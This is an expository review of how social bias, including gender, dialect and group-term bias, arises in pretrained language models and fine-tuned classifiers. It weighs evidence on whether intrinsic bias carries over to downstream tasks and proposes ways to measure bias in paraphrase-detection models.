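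Dialects are much rarer still. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to look for African American English in 12 collections of pretraining text. It flagged 0.03% of the documents in OpenWebText, which is part of RoBERTa's training data, and as few as 0.007% in another general collection. The true shares could be lower, because when speakers of the dialect checked a sample from one collection, they found none of its features in more than half of the texts.

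Filtering is part of the reason. The developers of the C4 web collection removed pages that contained any word on a banned list. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), this removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 6.2% of those in the English associated with White Americans. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality, and most of them were also more likely to keep mainstream English than African American English.

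It is less clear that splitting words into pieces causes the poor performance on dialects. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found that tweets in African American English take about 0.07 more tokens per word than the same tweets rewritten in Standard American English. But Singapore English had the largest fall in accuracy in the experiments of Ziems and colleagues, even though texts rewritten in it take fewer tokens than the standard versions, perhaps because the rewriting rules drop small words.

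In two experiments, changing the tokens did not consistently reduce the performance gap between dialects. Yang gave nine language models reasoning questions split into single characters. The accuracy gap between the two American varieties widened in five models and narrowed in four. Those models had been trained on ordinary tokens, so the test could not undo any harm that splitting had done during training. Wegmann and colleagues avoided this problem by pretraining BERT from scratch with different vocabularies. Rewriting the test sentences of four classification tasks in various dialects lowered average scores by about 2 points, whether the vocabulary had 500 tokens or 128,000.

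That leaves the shortage of dialect text as the more likely cause. Yang also compared the changes that different texts would make to a model's weights during training. The changes from a question in Standard American English and from the same question in African American English were less similar than the changes from two unrelated texts in Standard American English. What a model learns from standard text may therefore carry over poorly to dialect.

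### Labels that favour a group

The examples used for fine-tuning can be biased themselves, such as when managers have rated men too highly. Isley and colleagues created this situation by adding an average of b points to each man's admission score and subtracting b from each woman's. If a model learns these labels as well as its vectors allow, switching an application's gender cues from female to male changes the predicted score by

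bias = bias with the original scores + 2b × E

where E is how much the switch changes the probability, judged from the vectors, that the applicant is a man. E was 0.912 and the bias with the original scores was −0.67. With b = 1, the formula gives −0.67 + 1.82 = 1.15 points in favour of men, and the measured bias was very close to the formula's values. If the programme had admitted the top 20% of applicants by predicted score, an advantage of b = 2.5 would have excluded almost all women.

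In this formula, the labels supply the bias and the vectors determine how much of it gets through. If the vectors contained no trace of gender, E would be zero and the switch would not pick up the unfair labels. The researchers came close to this by replacing the vectors with 396 measures that admissions staff considered relevant, such as grades in particular subjects, which a language model extracted from the applications. The switch then had virtually no effect, and the admitted group had more women and better original scores than with redacted text. (The method had an advantage, since staff from the same programme had helped to choose the measures and had also given the original scores.)

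A classifier does not necessarily use information about a social group just because its vectors contain it. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, found that two factors predict whether a fine-tuned model relies on a feature: how easily a simple classifier can extract it from the pretrained model, and how much evidence the fine-tuning data give for it. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), models sometimes favoured an easy feature over a harder one that predicted the label better. Since gender is very easy to extract from text vectors, a classifier may use it even when its link to the labels is fairly weak.

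### Equal accuracy with different features

You can't tell from a model's test accuracy which feature it uses. In the invented example below, 90% of the nurses are women and 90% of the surgeons are men. One rule predicts the job from the pronoun, while the other uses the biography's description of the person's work and is wrong for one in ten people in every group.

| Group | People | Correct by pronoun | Correct by work |
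|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 90 | 90 | 81 |
| Male nurses | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Female surgeons | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Male surgeons | 90 | 90 | 81 |
| Everyone | 200 | 180 | 180 |

Both rules are 90% accurate. For surgeons, the true positive rate for women minus the rate for men is −100 percentage points with the pronoun rule and zero with the other rule. Training that rewards only accuracy favors neither rule, so which one the classifier learns may depend on chance or ease of extraction.

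Real models also differ in this way. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out which person a pronoun refers to. The 100 models differed only in the random numbers used in training, and their accuracy ranged from 96.0% to 96.5%. They then tested the models on sentences in which the grammar or meaning determines the answer but a model might rely on gender and occupation instead.

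The correlation between the models' preferences and women's share of each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. The strength of this correlation was almost unrelated to a model's accuracy (rank correlation 0.08). Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained version tended to have similar levels of bias, so chance events in pretraining can affect the finished classifier. The same paper found a similar spread in models that score sentence similarity.

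### How the routes combine

Biases from different routes can cancel out. In the admissions data, the bias with the original scores was −0.67, against men, and unfair labels added 1.82b in the other direction. At b = 0.37 the total would be zero, so switching the gender cues would make the model look fair even though its labels favoured men by 0.74 points.

These routes can also reinforce each other. In Yang's experiments, a simple classifier used a model's internal vectors to distinguish questions in African American English from questions in the standard variety with at least 99% accuracy. If annotators have marked harmless posts in African American English as offensive, the dialect is an easy feature for a toxicity filter to use. The meaning of the posts is harder to extract because the pretraining data contained so little similar text. This poor coverage would then push the filter towards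 relying on dialect, which the labels have made misleading.

*LEVI* (2024) argues on theoretical grounds that such combinations can arise from spurious features, which help to predict the label in some data without being a good reason for it. Fine-tuning on clean data may not remove the influence of spurious features in the pretrained model, and if the fine-tuning data contain other spurious features, both sets affect the result. The fine-tuned model can generalise worse than the pretrained model or one trained from scratch.

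Strictly, a classifier inherits a bias only if the pretrained model causes it and the task labels do not. Group directions, proxies and poor coverage can all lead to unequal predictions even when every label is fair. Biased labels can bias even a bag-of-words classifier, which uses no pretrained model. When the labels are biased, a pretrained model may make the group easier to detect, but the labels determine which group is disadvantaged.

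By this standard, the recruitment study by Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys and the admissions study by Isley and colleagues contain little evidence of inheritance, because the researchers deliberately trained most of their models on biased scores. The studies mainly show that classifiers built on pretrained vectors can learn bias from their labels. The exception is the bias against men that appeared with the original admission scores, which probably came from information the vectors left out rather than a stereotype they contained. To separate bias in the pretrained model from bias in the labelled data, researchers have to vary each while keeping the other fixed.

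## Does bias in the pretrained model determine bias in the classifier?

If it does, the developers of a few popular pretrained models could prevent much unequal treatment by removing stereotypes once, before anyone fine-tunes the model. Steed and colleagues tested this idea, the bias transfer hypothesis, by changing first the pretrained model and then the labelled data, each time keeping the other fixed. Most later studies agree that removing stereotypes before fine-tuning does little by itself to reduce the classifier's bias, but a few have found that bias, or its removal, carries over.

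### RoBERTa with and without its pretraining

Steed and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa for two tasks. The first was to predict occupations from biographies collected by De-Arteaga and colleagues, with the pronouns removed. The second was to flag toxic comments in a set of nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They used 50 terms, such as "gay" and "Muslim", to identify which group a comment mentioned.

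For occupations, the measure of intrinsic bias was the pronoun score of Kurita and colleagues, and the measure of extrinsic bias was the true positive rate for she/her biographies divided by the rate for he/him biographies. For comments, RoBERTa filled the blank in sentences such as "gay people are ___", and a sentiment classifier rated how negative its 20 most probable words were. The extrinsic measure was the false positive rate for harmless comments that mention a term, divided by the rate for all harmless comments. (The formula printed in the paper gives the rate of missed toxic comments instead, but the text describes false positives, as do the slides that Steed and colleagues prepared for a talk.)

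They changed the pretrained model in three ways: replacing its weights with random numbers, which amounts to no pretraining; adding random noise to its word vectors; and applying Sent-Debias, which subtracts gender directions from a model's vectors, at up to 50 times its normal strength. The table shows how closely the pattern of bias across occupations or group terms matched that of the unaltered model, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

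| Change to RoBERTa | Occupations, before fine-tuning | Occupations, in the classifier | Comments, before fine-tuning | Comments, in the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | −0.08 | 0.93 | −0.21 | 0.64 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Uniform noise | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Sent-Debias | 0.87 | 0.96 | not tested | not tested |

Without pretraining, the original pattern of pronoun bias disappeared, but the finished classifier still favoured almost the same genders in the same occupations. Pretraining raised its accuracy from 80.4% to 86.3%, but the disparities appeared without it. The overall size of the gaps, which a correlation ignores, also changed little. The classifier was about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a he/him biography as from a she/her one, however much gender information Sent-Debias removed.

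The results for comments are less clear. Skipping pretraining or adding noise slightly reduced the typical bias but not the largest biases, such as the one against "gay". The classifier without pretraining is also hard to compare with ordinary RoBERTa, because it was right only 67.4% of the time and RoBERTa was right 94.3% of the time.

### How much the task data account for

In the unaltered model, intrinsic and extrinsic bias did go together, with a correlation of 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for comments. One could cause the other, but both could also come from the same social pattern. Most nurses are women, so general web text and a set of biographies will both associate nursing with women. To separate these explanations, Steed and colleagues fitted a regression:

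ln(true positive rate ratio) = β₀ + β₁ × pronoun score + β₂ × share of she/her biographies + adjustments for the test sentence and the version of the model

Across the pretrained versions, β₁ was −0.018 and β₂ was 0.633. The predicted ratio is 6.5% higher (e^0.0633 = 1.065) when the share of she/her biographies in an occupation is 10 percentage points higher. Sent-Debias lowered the pronoun score for nurses by 0.3, which corresponds to a rise of only 0.5% (e^0.0054 = 1.005). The negative sign of β₁ is also the opposite of what the bias transfer hypothesis predicts. In the unaltered model, the coefficient on the pronoun score was 0.043 when the regression left out the share of she/her biographies and −0.068 when it controlled for that share. The task data therefore account for the original correlation.

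For comments, negative sentiment still correlates with the false positive rate after controlling for the share of a term's mentions in the task data that are toxic. An increase of one standard deviation in negative sentiment goes with a 3.7% higher false positive rate, and an increase of 10 points in the toxic share goes with a 6.3% higher rate. Adding the toxic share to the regression for the unaltered model raised the proportion of variation it explained from 7% to 29%, but changed the coefficient on negative sentiment only from 0.569 to 0.568. In the models without pretraining, that coefficient was close to zero. One would expect this if RoBERTa had learned something about these terms in pretraining that still affected the classifier. The regression probably overstates the statistical significance of these results, because it counts each term once for every test sentence.

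### Changing the labelled data

Steed and colleagues balanced the data by dropping biographies until each occupation had equal numbers of she/her and he/him biographies. The pattern of gaps still had a correlation of 0.94 with the original. Their explanation is that balancing changes how many biographies of women there are but not how those biographies describe the women's work. The 6.5% figure therefore describes how occupations differ from one another and does not predict what will happen if a developer changes the share of she/her biographies.

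With the Wikipedia comments, they also deleted every training comment that mentioned one of the groups, both with and without pretraining. The table again gives the correlation with the ordinary classifier's pattern of bias.

| Training comments | With pretraining | Without pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 (the ordinary classifier) | 0.64 |
| None that mention the groups | 0.93 | 0.09 |

The clearest evidence of inherited bias in the study is that the pretrained classifier had almost the same biases when it was trained without any labelled comments containing these terms. Without pretraining, deleting those comments eliminated the original pattern. The pretrained classifier labelled the single word "gay" as toxic. Steed and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa had learned from the web that people often use the word as an insult.

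But the labelled comments also produced much of the pattern without any pretraining, and even a few mentions had this effect. Pretraining and the task data can each introduce the bias, so removing it from only one may achieve little. This would explain why both Sent-Debias and balanced data failed.

Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated most of these experiments with BERT and also found that balancing the pronouns made no difference. They then looked for words whose BERT vectors were close to those of "he" and "she", and deleted the top 75 from the biographies. After fine-tuning on the edited text, the gap was smaller for every occupation, and without pretraining it was almost zero. Changes to the task data can therefore help a pretrained model if they remove the words that act as proxies for gender. (The paper's abstract suggests that even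 slight changes to the data have a significant effect, but the balancing experiment contradicts this.)

### Ranking models by their intrinsic bias

*Debiasing isn't enough!* (Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki, 2022) reports that a 2021 study by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found weak or negative correlations between intrinsic bias in static word embeddings and bias in the tasks they were used for. The study measured intrinsic bias with the Word Embedding Association Test, and the tasks were detecting hate speech and working out whom a pronoun refers to.

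Changes to a static embedding can still affect a classifier. *How Far Can It Go?* (Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which Prost and colleagues removed gender from GloVe vectors before training a classifier on the biographies. The standard method of Bolukbasi and colleagues could make the classifier less fair, but a stronger version gave the fairest results of the methods tested and kept accuracy high.

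Kaneko and colleagues asked the same question about BERT and similar models. They took seven pretrained models and made three versions of each with different methods of reducing gender bias, for a total of 28. They compared the models' rankings on three intrinsic tests with their rankings after fine-tuning, using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

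A τ of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The table shows τ for predicting occupations from biographies and for judging whether one sentence implies another. For both tasks, extrinsic bias is a difference in results between women and men.

| Intrinsic test | Occupations | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet | −0.02 | 0.22 |
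| CrowS-Pairs | −0.17 | 0.16 |
| Probability of all the visible words | −0.20 | 0.30 |

Only the correlation of 0.30 is statistically significant. It means that the intrinsic test put about 65% of pairs of models in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. For occupations, all three tests did slightly worse than guessing. When the models were tested again after fine-tuning, none of the six correlations was significant. The 28 models come from only seven originals, so they are not independent, and the data can't rule out a moderate relationship.

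All three methods of reducing bias lowered the scores on the intrinsic tests, but bias tended to increase in the occupation and implication tasks. It fell in a task that scores how similar two sentences are. Kaneko and colleagues also measured bias every 500 steps during fine-tuning and found that it rose in both the original and the altered models. They concluded that the altered models relearn bias from the task data. That is plausible, but a classifier that has barely started training recognises hardly anyone's occupation, so its recognition rates for women and men can't differ much. Some of the rise would probably occur in any model as it got better at the task.

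### Mitigation before fine-tuning

Tokpo and colleagues examined why reducing intrinsic bias has so little effect. They applied three debiasing methods to the larger versions of BERT and ALBERT: Sent-Debias, Context-debias and counterfactual pretraining. Context-debias retrains the model so that the vectors of words such as "nurse" are at right angles to those of gendered words. Counterfactual pretraining adds copies of sentences with the genders swapped to the pretraining text.

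They then trained a simple classifier to distinguish the vectors of female words such as "aunt" from those of male words such as "uncle", and applied it to stereotyped words such as "nurse" and "carpenter". The more often the classifier's answers matched the stereotypes, the more gender information the model still contained. The table gives the results for BERT. The last column is the average true positive rate gap for 14 occupations held mostly by one gender.

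| Method | Cosine test, effect size | Pronoun probability score | Stereotyped words matched | Gap in biographies, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.68 | 1.30 | 78% | 13.5 |
| Context-debias | 0.26 | 1.65 | 62% | 14.0 |
| Sent-Debias | 1.68 | 0.51 | 76% | 13.2 |
| Counterfactual pretraining | 1.15 | 0.41 | 75% | 13.2 |

Context-debias appears to succeed on the cosine test and fail on the pronoun test, while Sent-Debias shows the opposite pattern. Neither method changed the gap in the biographies by more than the margin of error of 2 to 3 points. With Sent-Debias, the simple classifier's confidence fell by 90%, but its answers matched the stereotypes almost as often as before. Gonen and Goldberg had found the same problem in word embeddings.

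Sent-Debias did make the classifier less sensitive to explicit gender words. When the researchers swapped these words in a biography, the classifier's probabilities changed by an average of 0.007, compared with 0.051 for ordinary BERT. The method removes gender directions from the vector for the whole text, which is the classifier's input, so an explicit "she" or "he" has little effect. But it leaves enough indirect clues to gender for the true positive rate gap to persist.

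Changing the task data was more effective in a second task, detecting toxic comments about women and men. With ordinary BERT, the gap in false positive rates was 11.8 points. The three methods gave gaps of 10.8 to 12.8 points, while adding gender-swapped copies of the training comments reduced the gap to 6.5 points. Combining the swapped copies with counterfactual pretraining reduced it to 3.8 points. A possible explanation is that mitigation in the pretrained model matters only once the task data no longer contain the same bias. But the margins of error are about 2 points, and in ALBERT the combination did slightly worse than the swapped copies alone.

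Tokpo and colleagues also criticised Steed and colleagues' main experiment. Sent-Debias changes only a model's output, not its inner layers, so the pronoun score can improve without much change to the associations inside the model. If so, Steed and colleagues did not really test what happens when those associations weaken. The objection has some merit, but it applies only to Sent-Debias. The models without pretraining had no such associations, and they still produced nearly the same gaps in the biographies.

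### Mitigation during an earlier task

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on one task while reducing bias, then replaced the added layer and fine-tuned the model on another task without further mitigation. If the reduction in bias lasted, one organisation could do the mitigation and many others could use the resulting model without collecting data about social groups.

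For hate speech, they reduced bias by penalising the model for relying on words such as "Muslim" and "black":

loss = prediction loss + α × Σ φ(w, x)²

Here φ(w, x) is how much removing the group word w from the text x changes the model's prediction, and α sets the strength of the penalty. They used posts from the social network Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront, with each serving as the earlier task for the other. To measure bias, they calculated how far the false positive rate for simple test sentences about each group was from the overall rate, then added up these differences. A lower total means less bias.

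| Training | Gab | Stormfront |
|---|---|---|
| Final task only | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| Earlier task, no penalty | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| Earlier task with the penalty | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| Final task only, with the penalty | 4.2 | 3.8 |

Bias fell after mitigation in the earlier task, but most of the improvement also appears in the second row, where the model had extra training on hate speech without mitigation. The penalty accounts for a further 1.8 points on Gab and 1.4 on Stormfront, both within the variation between repeated runs. Applying the penalty in the final task worked far better. On actual Stormfront posts, the gap between groups was about 18 points with or without the earlier task.

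The evidence is firmer for African American English. Jin and colleagues tested toxicity classifiers on 20,000 tweets that a dialect detector had identified as African American English. They counted all the tweets as harmless, and 93% of a sample they checked by hand were clearly not toxic. The classifier labelled 79.0% of the tweets harmless when the model had been trained on an earlier task without mitigation, and 81.2% when that earlier task included adversarial training to hide the dialect. Results varied between runs by about 1 percentage point without mitigation and 0.2 with it.

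Adversarial training in an earlier task only slightly reduced bias in occupation classification. Jin and colleagues used half of the biographies for the earlier task and the other half for the final one. The average true positive rate gap was 13.8 points with the second half alone, 12.6 after ordinary training on the first half, and 12.0 after adversarial training on it. Adversarial training in the final task reduced the gap to 9.6. In a test on pronouns, the gap was 9.3 points with mitigation in the earlier task, 10.5 without mitigation, and 8.0 without the earlier task.

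To explain why some of the benefit lasts, Jin and colleagues tracked how much the group words affected predictions during fine-tuning on the final task. After mitigation, these words had little influence at the start, and the gradients that would have increased that influence were small, so fine-tuning had little tendency to restore the bias.

Kaneko and colleagues say their results contradict those of Jin and colleagues. They describe the earlier study as limited to two datasets about gender, but it used six datasets and covered three kinds of bias. The two studies also changed different things. Kaneko and colleagues weakened general associations between words, while Jin and colleagues trained the model not to use group words when making a decision, and most of their final tasks required a very similar decision.

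### Balancing answers about money

*Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2026) offers the best recent evidence that reducing intrinsic bias can make decisions fairer. The researchers asked three small chat models, from the Llama, Gemma and Phi families, questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. They then trained each model to give the two answers equal probability, while keeping its responses to neutral prompts close to the originals. The average difference between the two probabilities fell from 0.56 to 0.06 in the Llama model, and by similar proportions in the other two.

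The researchers next fine-tuned the models to make predictions about people, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000, from each person's details, including sex, written out as text. They compared models with and without the balancing, using three models, three datasets and three measures of the difference between women and men. With balancing, the difference was smaller in 23 of the 27 comparisons and larger in four, and accuracy did not change significantly.

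The balancing removed 85% to 93% of the intrinsic bias, but it reduced the difference in error rates for predicting income by only 7% to 11%, from 0.300 to 0.280 in Llama, from 0.315 to 0.280 in Gemma and from 0.399 to 0.362 in Phi. Some of this improvement might come from the extra training, because the main comparison lacks a control model with the same amount of extra training but no balancing. Still, the direction is fairly consistent across the models. The task also suited the method, because both the balancing and the predictions dealt with women, men and money.

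### Bias before and after prompting

People often adapt large language models by writing instructions, which leaves the weights unchanged. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, tested four such models with 7 to 70 billion weights on sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun. The task was to decide which person the pronoun referred to. For each of 40 occupations, they measured

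selection bias = how often the model picks the occupation when the pronoun is male − how often it picks it when the pronoun is female

They calculated this first from the probabilities the model gave each occupation as a continuation of the text, and then from its answers to a multiple-choice question. The correlation between the two measurements was at least 0.94 for every model. On a different set of questions, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality.

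Using the same measure for both tests avoids a problem that affected earlier studies, but also makes a high correlation easier to get. The tests use the same sentences and weights and differ only in the wording around each sentence, so the result is close to a check that the model behaves consistently. Sivakumar and colleagues say they are not making a causal claim.

The amount of bias can also change even when the correlation is high. In the largest model, Llama 3 70B, a prompt that contained no examples reduced the average selection bias from 22.0% to 9.9%, but the correlation was 0.94, so the order of the occupations was nearly unchanged. Prompts can even reverse the order. When the researchers began each question with a false generalisation, such as that all flutists are men and all drummers are women, the correlation for this model became −0.80. In Falcon 40B, it was 0.87 with the same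 technique.

### Why the results differ

Steed and colleagues and Sivakumar and colleagues calculated correlations across occupations within a model, while Kaneko and colleagues calculated them across models. Suppose two models both associate nursing with women and engineering with men, one strongly and the other weakly. Within each model, the occupations could stay in the same order after fine-tuning, giving a correlation of 1, even if the model that started with the weaker bias ended up with the stronger one. The correlation of 0.94 is therefore no help in choosing between models.

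Poor measures probably account for some of the weak correlations. If two scores contain random error, the correlation between them is lower than the true one:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

Reliability here is the correlation a score would have with a repeat of the same test. If two measures have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, a true correlation of 0.7 between them would appear as 0.44. Small changes in wording can reverse individual results on CrowS-Pairs, so its reliability may well be low.

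The choice of measure also matters. Sivakumar and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Orgad and colleagues reduced bias during fine-tuning and then looked for changes inside the model. The study suggested that a redesigned intrinsic measure could indicate classifier bias better than the usual association test. Tokpo and colleagues explain that this measure is based on how easily a classifier can extract gender from the model's vectors. This is good evidence that bias inside a fine-tuned model can reflect bias in its decisions. But because Orgad and colleagues changed the fine-tuning and not the pretraining, it does not show that bias in the original model determines bias in the classifier. Better measures also couldn't overturn the results of Steed and colleagues for the model without pretraining, because comparing finished classifiers requires no intrinsic score.

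The difference between prompting and fine-tuning explains more. A prompted model has no labelled task data apart from any examples in the prompt, so most of its bias has to come from earlier training. Fine-tuning on biographies adds a large second source of bias. But changing the weights is not enough to erase a pattern. Sivakumar and colleagues also compared two models before and after their developers fine-tuned them to follow instructions, and the correlations in selection bias were 0.98 and 0.99. General instructions presumably contain far less information about who works in which job than hundreds of thousands of biographies.

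The same reasoning suggests that the amount of task data should matter. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) cite research on image classifiers in which bias from pretraining affected the final model only if the fine-tuning data were scarce or biased. Their experiments with 29 models that match images to text found no consistent link between bias before and after adaptation. Models that started out different became more alike as they adapted to the same task, which would weaken any such link.

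For text, evidence on whether the amount of training data matters is limited. Kaneko and colleagues found that the effects of mitigation persisted best in the task with only 5,700 training examples, compared with 251,000 for occupations and 392,700 for implication. But the smallest dataset also had the most even balance of male and female words, and the largest had the least even, so either quantity or balance could explain the result. Arzaghi and colleagues saw their biggest changes on a small set of German credit records, where balancing the pretrained model cut the difference in error rates from 0.214 to 0.109 in Phi but raised it from 0.130 to 0.240 in Llama. A pretrained model may have more influence when there are few training examples, but the test included so few people that chance could also produce changes this large.

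## What would social bias look like in a model that judges paraphrases?

Much of the bias in a fine-tuned classifier can come from its labelled examples. Developers usually train and test paraphrase models on pairs of English sentences that people have labelled as having the same meaning or not. Three widely used collections are the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus, Quora Question Pairs and PAWS. They differ in whose writing they contain and in how strictly they define "the same meaning".

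### Where the sentence pairs come from

The Microsoft corpus contains 5,801 pairs of sentences from online news. *Unsupervised Construction of Large Paraphrase Corpora* (Dolan, Quirk and Brockett, 2004) describes the source as groups of articles on the same topic from thousands of news websites. Software selected pairs of similar length that shared at least three words, and a classifier picked out the likely paraphrases. Two people then judged each pair, and a third settled any disagreement. The raters accepted 67% of the pairs and agreed with each other 84% of the time, according to *Automatically Constructing a Corpus of Sentential Paraphrases* (Dolan and Brockett, 2005).

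The definition of a paraphrase was deliberately loose, because a strict one would have excluded almost everything but nearly identical sentences. Raters accepted a pair if the sentences meant the same thing "at a high level", even if one contained details that the other lacked. They also had to treat a pronoun as equivalent to the full phrase it stood for. Training on these labels can therefore encourage a model to match "the surgeon" in one sentence with "he" or "she" in the other, and an association between jobs and genders could affect how likely it is to match each pronoun.

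Quora Question Pairs is far larger, with over 400,000 pairs from the question-and-answer site Quora. According to the company's announcement, reproduced in Baselight's *First Quora Dataset Release*, the first sample had too many duplicates, so Quora added non-duplicate pairs, including questions on related topics. Quora warned that the resulting dataset does not represent what people ask on the site. The human labels are "inherently subjective" and some may be wrong, according to a description of the data in GitHub's *Quora Question Pair Analysis*.

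Few non-duplicate pairs in Quora's data share nearly all their words, so a model can do well by treating similar wording as similar meaning. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, built a dataset of 108,463 pairs to prevent this. They took sentences from Quora and Wikipedia and used software to swap words, turning "Can a bad person become good?" into "Can a good person become bad?" They also translated Wikipedia sentences into German and back, which mostly produced true paraphrases. Five people judged each pair. BERT fine-tuned on Quora's data correctly classified 90.5% of ordinary Quora pairs but only 33.5% of the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to its training raised its accuracy on those PAWS pairs to 85.0% and left its accuracy on ordinary Quora pairs unchanged.

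Researchers still use these datasets. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026), for example, uses both Quora's data and PAWS. None of the three datasets labels its writers' dialect or social group. The Microsoft corpus consists of professional news writing. PAWS probably favours standard English even more than its sources, because the software kept only rearrangements that a language model scored as probable, and annotators then corrected the grammar. Quora's questions come from ordinary users, and the copy on Hugging Face includes several about Indian entrance exams, so some of the writers are probably Indian. High accuracy on these datasets is therefore weak evidence that a model works well for people who write in, for example, African American English.

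### Reading sentences together or separately

BERT normally judges paraphrases as a cross-encoder, a model that reads both sentences together. It can compare each word in one sentence with the words in the other, but it has to run again for every pair. Finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences takes 10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000 comparisons, or about 65 hours on a single graphics processor (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019, *Sentence-BERT*).

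They developed a bi-encoder, which did the same job in about five seconds. A bi-encoder turns each sentence into a vector separately and then compares the vectors, usually by their cosine. BERT would take more than 50 hours to compare a new question with the 40 million already on Quora, while a bi-encoder with a suitable index could find the closest match in milliseconds.

The bi-encoder averages the contextual vectors of the tokens in a sentence. Without fine-tuning, these averages capture meaning poorly. Reimers and Gurevych tested them on semantic textual similarity, the task of scoring how close two sentences are in meaning. The average correlation with human scores was 0.55 for BERT's vectors and 0.61 for averaged GloVe vectors. Fine-tuning BERT on sentence pairs labelled for implication raised its correlation to 0.75. A bi-encoder can therefore learn a good deal, including bias, from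 data unrelated to the site where it will run.

Bi-encoders are usually less accurate than cross-encoders. *Augmented SBERT* (2020) narrows the gap by using a cross-encoder to label extra sentence pairs and adding them to the bi-encoder's training data. If the cross-encoder treats social groups unequally, the bi-encoder could learn to do the same from its labels.

The two designs could also handle mentions of a group differently. A bi-encoder computes a sentence's vector without seeing the sentence it will be compared with, so any trace of a group in that vector affects every later comparison. A cross-encoder can in principle learn that "woman" matters when the other sentence has "man" in the same place, but not when both sentences have "woman".

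### Changing the group in one sentence or both

A toxicity filter reads one comment at a time, so a researcher can usually replace "women" with "men" and expect the same label. But some swaps should change the label. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) point out in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* that "That's so gay" is more likely to be an insult than "That's so straight". Such cases are common with paraphrases because the label depends on how the two sentences relate to each other.

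| Group changed in | Question 1 | Question 2 | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | How can a woman become a pilot? | What must a woman do to become a pilot? | duplicate |
| both | How can a man become a pilot? | What must a man do to become a pilot? | duplicate |
| one | How can a woman become a pilot? | What must a man do to become a pilot? | arguably not a duplicate |

The model's answer should stay the same if the group changes in both questions, but it may rightly change from "duplicate" to "not duplicate" if the group changes in only one. A site might still merge the last pair, though, if the advice is the same for everyone. Place names work in a similar way. In the copy of Quora's data on Hugging Face, one question asks about highly regarded design firms in Seattle and another asks about those in Chicago, and the pair is labeled "not duplicate".

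Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested both situations with people's names, using BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on Quora's data. When they replaced a name in both questions, the answer should have stayed the same, but BERT's changed for 11.8% of pairs and RoBERTa's for 9.4%. When they replaced the name in only one question, the correct answer was "not duplicate", and BERT was wrong for 35.1% of pairs and RoBERTa for 30.1%. A bias test that counted every changed answer as a failure would mark models wrong for correctly changing their answer when only one name was replaced. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) discusses the same distinction between changes that should affect the output and changes that should not, for tests of large language models.

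A model can also appear fair because it is not sensitive enough to gender. Ribeiro and colleagues gave BERT and RoBERTa pairs such as "If Joshua and Chloe were alone, do you think he would reject her?" and the same question with "she would reject him". The two questions have different meanings, but BERT misjudged 79.0% of such pairs and RoBERTa 96.6%. A model that ignored pronouns completely would never change its answer after a gender swap, but it also couldn't tell these questions apart.

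For the same reason, some remedies for bias in ordinary classifiers don't suit paraphrase models. Garg, Perot and colleagues tested a method called blindness, which replaces every identity word with the same token. This can stop a toxicity filter from treating "gay" and "straight" differently. But in a paraphrase model, it would make "Why do Muslims fast?" and "Why do Jews fast?" identical.

Even a swap in both sentences needs care. If a question compares women with men, the researcher has to exchange the two words, since replacing only "women" would compare men with men. Related words may have to change too. Garg, Perot and colleagues give the example of "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple", where changing only the religion would leave the wrong place of worship. If one question contains "nuns" and the other "women in convents", replacing "women" with "men" means the two questions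 no longer match.

### How to measure the failures

The flip rate also works for paraphrase models if the researcher swaps the group in both sentences. For a model f and a set D of sentence pairs (x, y), which become (x̃, ỹ) after a valid swap, it is

flip rate = |{(x, y) in D : f(x̃, ỹ) ≠ f(x, y)}| / |D|

A researcher can also record the average change in the probability p of "duplicate":

average change = mean of |p(x̃, ỹ) − p(x, y)| over D

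To find out which group the model treats worse, the researcher also needs the correct labels to compare the model's errors before and after the swap. For example, a model might wrongly label 8% of question pairs with different meanings as paraphrases when both questions mention Muslims, and 5% when both mention Christians.

A second kind of failure is a stereotype in the similarity score itself. The association gap compares a sentence about an occupation with one about a woman and one about a man:

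association gap = s("The nurse is eating lunch", "A woman is eating lunch") − s("The nurse is eating lunch", "A man is eating lunch")

Here s is the similarity that the model assigns. If the scores are 0.70 and 0.60, the gap is 0.10. Neither sentence is a full paraphrase of the one about the nurse, whose gender is unknown. A system that treats any score above 0.65 as a match would nevertheless accept the sentence about the woman and reject the one about the man. In a bi-encoder with vectors of length 1, the gap equals

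v(nurse) · (v(woman) − v(man))

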